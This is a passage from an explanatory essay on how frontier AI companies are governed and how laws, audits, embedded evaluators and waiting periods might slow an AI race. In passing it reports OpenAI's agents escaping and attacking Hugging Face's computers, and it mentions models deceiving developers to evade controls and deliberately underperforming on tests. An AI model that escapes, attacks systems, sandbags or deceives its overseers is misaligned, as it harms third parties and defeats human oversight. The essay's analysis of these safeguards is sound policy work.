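The staff had reasons besides money to revolt. Many of them liked working for Altman, and the directors gave them almost no explanation. The board might have kept more of them if it had given a clear public reason and had a replacement ready. An outside review later found that the dispute was caused by a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, so nobody knows whether the same employees would have defended Altman if the board had said he was about to release a model that could kill people.

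OpenAI's old board also knew too little. Toner said in 2024 that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board that hears about a release when the public does is too late to stop it, though it can still punish someone for it.

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after former employees and others objected, and after it held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares.

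The attorneys general agreed not to block the change on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests, according to the terms that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can even halt a release that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
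- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including that committee's chair, had to be people who don't sit on the company's board, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains.
- The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* adds that they can go to court if a dispute arises.

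The rule about the mission goes further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance safety against profit. Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser who had helped organize opposition to the restructuring, counted this rule and the committee's power as two "silver linings". But the directors decide which issues concern safety, and a director could honestly believe that an early release serves humanity. So the rule bars the board from weighing profit in safety decisions but doesn't require it to be cautious.

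Critics doubt the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not for Private Gain, the campaign that Hedley helped organize, describes the foundation's right to fire the company's directors as "non-exclusive". If others can fire them too, the foundation could lose a director it trusted, although it would still choose the replacement.

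Many of the same people sit on both boards, which makes it awkward for the foundation to overrule the company. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote, so at least one alignment researcher from outside management should hear the company board's discussions.

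In an ordinary release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether those safeguards are enough. The foundation's committee can overrule that decision, but there's no public sign that it ever has. It didn't stop GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached its top danger level for hacking. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's safety chief explained the decision, and nothing public suggests that the committee forced it. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has made demands in private or agreed with management each time, and Aprill points out that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

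### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general negotiated conditions like these with it. It has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and choose most of its directors. In 2023, the trust could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise that to three as time passed and it raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of seven.

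Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, describes how control of the company is divided among several groups. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% share lets them decide most other votes, including elections for the remaining directors. Other employees receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters. Members of the public can buy shares, but Anthropic warned that they generally won't be able to change the result of any vote.

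The board can fire the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but doing so takes four of its seven votes. If the three directors whom the founders elect all supported him, the other four would all have to vote to remove him. One hesitant director would keep him in the job, unless the trust replaced that person first.

A vacancy would make this harder still. In October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could then break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own job, but he might not in a vote on whether to release a model. With three directors on each side, Amodei could then have decided the release.

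It's also unclear who besides Amodei and his managers can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic hadn't published.

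These accounts are probably compatible. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then ask its directors to vote against them. It is less clear whether the trust would hear about an ordinary release or a worrying result inside the company. In early October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, which made it impossible to check for other limits on the trust.

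Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Such a rule is useful because trustees can become foolish or corrupt, and someone should be able to stop them. But it also gives employees a formal role in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where staff had to threaten to quit to get their chief executive back. Anthropic's employees could help its founders by voting.

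Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Four of the five places are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The same is true of the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They can hire experts, and running a drug company requires many decisions about whether a product is safe enough to sell, but none of these six people could easily tell whether Anthropic's researchers had misread evidence that a model was deceptive. Christiano, who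 was one of the trust's first members and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, probably could.

The trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares, so a higher share price doesn't make them richer. They also elect their own successors. However, the founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

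### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other big American developers have more ordinary structures, and their founders have even more power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Page, whose views on AI helped frighten Musk into starting OpenAI, still has about as much formal influence over Google's AI as he had then. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

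Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, and he is both chairman and chief executive. Musk received shares with extra votes before SpaceX sold stock to the public in June 2026. SpaceX now owns his AI company, xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024.

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who outside management might learn of a problem |
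|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board; the foundation can replace the board | The chief executive; the foundation's safety committee | The safety committee, Christiano, and outside assessors with limited access |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors | Management; the board could presumably order it | The trust for certain actions, the board, and embedded evaluators |
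| Google | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | Management | Alphabet's board, if managers tell it |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg | Meta's board, if managers tell it |
| SpaceX | Hardly anyone without Musk's agreement | Musk | SpaceX's board, if managers tell it |

OpenAI and Anthropic do better on all three questions, at least on paper. Google has advantages that the table doesn't show. The head of its AI lab reports to someone who also runs a large search and advertising business, which a scandal over AI could damage. Google can also pay for much of its AI with advertising profits, so its directors could delay a model without worrying that the company would run out of money.

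Anthropic has less financial room. By Mowshowitz's count, it has $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can refuse to buy more stock. If the board held back an important model for a year, it would also have to explain how Anthropic could pay for its computing.

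### Employees as a check

Employees are often the first to notice a problem, and companies compete hard to hire and keep them. Their protests have sometimes changed what a company does. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

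That success didn't last. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. Staff may have less influence when their employer no longer fears losing them, or when they disagree among themselves. Employees also need to know about a project before they can write a letter opposing it, and a company can restrict a sensitive project to a few people.

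Owning company shares further complicates employees' role as a check. In 2023, OpenAI's staff acted as a check on the board rather than the chief executive. There were enough of them to stop the company from operating, and they used that power to bring him back after the board had judged him untrustworthy. An employee with most of her savings in company stock may also hesitate to report something that could delay a stock market listing or a share sale.

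OpenAI also used shares to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, it asked people who left to promise never to criticize it and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreements covered ordinary criticism as well as trade secrets, so a former safety researcher who signed couldn't have said publicly that OpenAI was careless. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The agreements had worked largely because they were secret. After Vox reported on them, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them and told former staff they were free to speak.

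The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture in which staff can criticize the company openly
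- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed

The independent body matters because a concern that goes only to managers may stop there. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo about what he considered poor security, and the company fired him in April 2024. He said the memo was a reason, which OpenAI denied, accusing him of leaking information. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, and a colleague with a similar worry would have had to decide whether to risk being fired for raising it. Some states now have laws protecting employees who raise such concerns.

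Even a company that welcomes bad news can fail to act on it. Nobody seems to have silenced the OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue before the attack on Hugging Face. Better protection for whistleblowers wouldn't have helped, because no one involved thought there was anything to report.

Resigning is usually an employee's last resort. When Jan Leike quit as co-leader of OpenAI's alignment team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and others who resigned drew attention to the problem, but each departure left the company with one fewer critic. Threatening to leave probably does more good than leaving, provided that enough people make the threat together and the company believes them.

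AI may weaken this check. The 700 people who threatened to leave OpenAI mattered because it couldn't build models without them. If AI does most of the research in a few years, a chief executive could lose as many people and carry on. This is a milder form of what Davidson and his colleagues describe, and it could arrive much earlier than robot soldiers. Employees who want anonymous reporting or a seat for an outside expert probably have a better chance of getting them if they ask while the company still needs their work.

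### Does founder control protect the mission?

The argument for giving founders a lasting majority is that ordinary shareholders would sooner or later choose profit over safety. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have broken the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

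The legal form alone doesn't guarantee that they would, because shareholders who want the money can elect different directors. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders elect the whole board, so an outsider couldn't win control by buying shares on the market. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's claim that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If they are, the arrangement helps by letting them delay a profitable model without fear that investors will replace them.

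Founder control isn't necessarily bad for investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That may be because better companies find it easier to get investors to accept fewer votes. High returns also aren't evidence that the founders kept their promises.

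Google went public in 2004 with "Don't be evil" in its prospectus and extra votes for its founders, Page and Brin, who said they wanted to be free to think about the long term. They have had enough votes to block almost anything ever since. Critics still accuse Google of abandoning the motto, and the company dropped its promise about weapons while the two men controlled it. Since they never lost control, they either changed their minds or didn't intervene.

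Anthropic's record also supports this. In February 2026, nine months before public shareholders had any votes, it gave up its promise to pause, citing competition as a reason. A founder with 50.1% of the vote would still face competition. That share might not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023 either, because the people pressuring it could withhold money, computers and labor without needing a vote.

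The public can do very little if the founders and directors of a public benefit corporation neglect its mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over whether directors balanced the different interests properly. At a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That is a small stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but few investors will sue a company for putting profit ahead of its mission. The law also protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment might approve, which leaves directors a lot of freedom. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

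The trust is the main check on Anthropic's leaders. It's better than what Meta and SpaceX have, since no separate body at either company can restrain the person in charge. But the trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's founders, and its independence will be hard to judge until it does. The founders also have some influence over the board members who are supposed to supervise them. Nasdaq usually requires that only independent directors choose board nominees, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee that chooses nominees.

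The number of people in control could also become very small. The seven members of the founders' company decide by majority how to vote their share, so at present four must agree. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If most members can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends only when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. With three left, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote. Once the arrangement ends, the trust would have the most power, and the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

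Founder control seems safer than ordinary shareholder control while the founders are careful, and more dangerous if they stop. Because of this uncertainty, investors elsewhere often ask for a time limit. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, wants special voting shares to expire within seven years unless the other shareholders renew them. Anthropic could adopt a similar limit but give the renewal vote to the trust, so that shareholders impatient for profit wouldn't gain control when the founders' control expired. The founders would then have to persuade the trust every few years that they were still the right people to be in charge.

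## Can laws and agreements slow a race?

A binding rule could let AI companies slow down without falling behind one another, and in 2026 many of their leaders asked for one. By early December there were a voluntary accord and some state laws, but none of them limits how fast anyone can make AI more capable.

### From a staff statement to a legislative plan

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, because competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines,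 added that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown in three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected a deal to test models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still.

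*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of their posts named a speed or a date. Altman did say that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, a costlier commitment than endorsing the essay.

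The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that track what models can do and how well aligned they are, and that keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways
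- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the repairs happen

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord sets no deadlines, no penalties for ignoring it and no limit on speed, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signers had already adopted several of the practices. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, credits the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

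Amodei asked for much more on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and also further training or internal use.
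3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for instance by blocking models whose safety hadn't kept up.

Amodei's position had changed quickly. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that mostly required disclosure. By June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* was calling for mandatory testing and a government able to block the deployment of dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe plane. In November, he added the speed limits and the power to block training inside a company.

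### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

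Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

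OpenAI's record is less clearly an example of pacing. It paused training twice and shelved a model, but mainly because its agents had escaped and its model had misbehaved. Its pilot with outside evaluators is narrower than the one Altman promised. By early December, rivals had known about Anthropic's delay for less than a week, so it was too early to tell whether they would match it.

### What disclosure can do

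Disclosure laws work mostly by exposing companies to embarrassment. When a company has to publish its safety plan and report its accidents, customers, journalists and opposing lawyers can use that information against it. Rivals also get some evidence of how careful the company is, which could make them less afraid to be careful too.

Three states have passed such laws:

- **California's SB 53** took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million per violation.
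- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois's SB 315** became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to make large frontier developers undergo yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

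The fines are tiny compared with what the companies spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter, or about $109 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals roughly 13 minutes of that spending. The fine wouldn't persuade a company to file an honest report if it thought the report would delay a launch by even a day.

How a law defines an incident matters at least as much. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so lawyers could dispute whether that attack would count. Yet outsiders most need to hear about near misses, because they happen before people get hurt.

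California also has each company write its own safety framework and penalizes companies that don't follow theirs, so the easiest way to comply is to promise little. This is one reason Amodei now wants testing that the companies don't design.

The federal government could also override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's proposed framework, opposes any federal override unless the federal law is at least as strong as that framework.

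### Whistleblowers and auditors

Protecting whistleblowers makes it riskier for managers to hide a problem, because any of several people might report it. California forbids large developers from punishing employees who handle safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires an anonymous reporting channel. But an engineer outside the safety teams might be the one who notices the danger, and may not have the same protection.

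Company leaders can also hear a warning and fail to act on it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety concerns from staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. An employee in that position could benefit from an outside regulator who was required to respond.

Audits don't depend on an insider being brave enough to speak up. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who want to be hired again. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for one kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did.

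The researchers then changed the arrangement for a random half of the plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

AI is harder to audit than smoke because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceptive. Still, the experiment is good evidence that who picks and pays the auditor can matter more than the auditor's honesty. The White House accord calls for an independent auditor but leaves the company to find one.

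### Can six people watch Anthropic?

An embedded evaluator sees more than an ordinary auditor, who may examine only finished models and the documents the company hands over. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Evaluators who can see unreleased models can also reassure a rival that a company isn't secretly racing. This makes them especially useful to any agreement, because companies could otherwise hide what their models can do.

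Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially.

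The results so far are mixed. In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal.

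Anthropic said it withheld the missing details because they could help other developers go faster. That is a real safety concern, but a company protecting trade secrets would also want to withhold them. Readers have to trust METR about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. A government agency with security clearances could check the full version without publishing it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

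In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, argues that a pay gap could compromise evaluators' independence. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that, he argues, will eventually apply for a job there, and may start going easy on the company well before applying. Karpf expects evaluators to become something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

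These criticisms are mostly right about a voluntary program, but they apply less to the one Amodei wants Congress to require. A law could fund evaluators through a fee on the whole industry, have a regulator assign them, and bar them from joining the company they evaluated for a year or two afterward. It could also forbid a company from expelling them. Until such a law passes, METR can tell the public what it concluded, but the company can end the arrangement.

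### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

A speed limit would make every company wait before using its best new model to develop the next one, so none would fall behind its rivals by waiting. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, while Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh.

The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose that it makes research k times as fast as the previous model did, and that the company keeps using the old one while it waits. Then:

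**delay to the next model = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ k)**

| The new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 81 days |

So the rule slows development only a little while AI contributes little to research, and slows it much more as self-improvement takes off, which is when people would most want it to. It also limits how quickly models can build their successors. A 90-day wait would allow only about four successive models a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. Anthropic still lets safety and security researchers use the new model during the wait, so they get a short head start.

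A company could get around such a rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of them different enough to trigger it. It could also label its research as safety work. That label could be honest, since people developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

Amodei's fifth principle targets the danger more directly, since it would make gains in capability wait for gains in safety. But someone would have to decide whether safety had kept up. There is no agreed test for this, and billions of dollars would depend on the decision.

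### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it hasn't become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would depend on what a system can do, unlike the state laws, which start from computing power and revenue.

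An effective ban on a product would remove the reward for building it. A company would lose nothing by holding back, because its competitors couldn't build the product either, and investors would have less reason to fund an attempt. A ban would therefore change incentives more than audits or waiting periods, which leave the reward in place.

The bill's weak point is the line it draws between legal and illegal systems. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A narrower definition would avoid that but might apply only once a company was very close to building a banned system. Casar has since said that a ban on recursive self-improvement alone is a priority for the next Congress. That may be easier to pass but no easier to define, because AI already does much of the companies' research and the law would have to specify how much to allow.

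An American ban also wouldn't bind anyone in China. Amodei rejects stopping partly for this reason, and thinks democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone have less reason to accept that limit, since on their view an American victory wouldn't help.

### Why rivals can't just agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A company can delay its own model, but if five companies agree to delay theirs, prosecutors may see a cartel that is withholding better products from customers. Companies risk fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

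In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, so that none would have to install them before the others. The companies settled without admitting they had done so. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI agreement, which would have the opposite purpose but would also involve rivals promising one another not to innovate too quickly.

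Good intentions are a weak defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that arguments against this choice should be made to Congress.

Companies can legally share safety research and lobby together for a law that slows them all. The Justice Department can tell them in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the companies involved a defense against competition claims. Any exemption would need to be narrow, or companies could use a meeting about safety to discuss prices.

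Amodei says some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and needs government support. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, since competition law blocks a joint promise but doesn't stop either man from acting without one.

### What verification would require

A company that keeps to an agreed pace while its rivals cheat would be worse off than if it had never agreed. Inspectors would therefore need to know roughly how many advanced chips each company has. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a secret model at night.

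A limit on computing power would also weaken over time, because better methods let a company do more with the same chips. Regulators could limit capability instead, but a model might deliberately perform badly on a test. OpenAI has published another possible measure, how well its models predict unseen text, and Parekh reports that Amodei welcomed it. Regulators using this measure would still need an inspector to confirm that the company had submitted its best model.

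How quickly inspectors find violations also matters. If they have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, a six-month project escapes them about 53% of the time. With a 30% monthly chance, it escapes about 12% of the time. Evaluators with constant access to a company's records ought to find violations sooner than a team that visits twice a year, provided they have enough people to read the records.

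The problem is much harder between countries. Amodei cites Cold War treaties as an example to follow. Those treaties limited missiles, which inspectors could count, whereas a copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives. China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but neither lets the other's inspectors into its data centers. A first agreement on pacing would probably have to be limited to American companies or a few allied countries.

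### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their owners also tried to influence who would write the rules. The largest group opposing strict regulation was Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants one light national standard instead of separate state laws. It raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state politics.

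On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead the group. So at the start of the election year, opponents of strict regulation had several times as much known funding as its supporters.

Spending did not guarantee wins in the early contests. In March, Leading the Future backed two candidates in Democratic primaries in Illinois: Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. A committee linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly defeated a challenger to her left.

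Leading the Future had also named Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Whatever the election result, a campaign like that can influence other legislators, because they see that they might also be targeted if they sponsor an AI law.

In November, the Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate from January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". That is plausible, but the election results don't measure what the money achieved, because both networks supported candidates from both parties and people had many other reasons to vote.

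The new Congress may not produce a law soon, either. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to make AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate after seeing the results of doing nothing.

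### Is this regulatory capture?

On the night the chief executives endorsed pacing, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Rules can favor big companies. Suppose testing, audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend only 0.04%. The state laws exempt smaller companies from their main requirements, and Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These limits protect start-ups, but not a company that has just grown large enough to threaten the leaders.

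Anthropic would also benefit from its own proposals, as Karpf points out, because it already does much of the testing that it wants the government to require. This benefit doesn't settle whether the proposals are self-interested, since it also fits Amodei's account, in which a careful company shows that a practice works and the law then requires it of everyone else.

The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would fall on whichever company had just trained the most capable model, and rivals could use the time to catch up. A leading company that wanted to protect its position would more likely ask for expensive licenses. The power to block training could hurt Anthropic as much as any other company, unless its executives expected regulators to favor it.

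The administration that Sacks has advised offers a better example of the danger. After a June order from Trump, officials and leading companies agreed on a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it. The public wouldn't know which models it covered, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful ones. A small company would also find an unpublished threshold harder to challenge than one in a public law. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework.

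Sacks's dare was a fair test, and Anthropic has partly met it by delaying a training run when no law required it and no rival had promised to do the same. It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, and they rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a painful sacrifice.

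A law can be good even if its sponsor supports it for selfish reasons. Carmakers may welcome a safety standard that their competitors will struggle to meet, and the standard can still save lives. Lawmakers don't have to determine Amodei's motives before asking whether each rule would reduce the danger and whether a version that was easier on small competitors would work as well.

### Should company heads set the pace?

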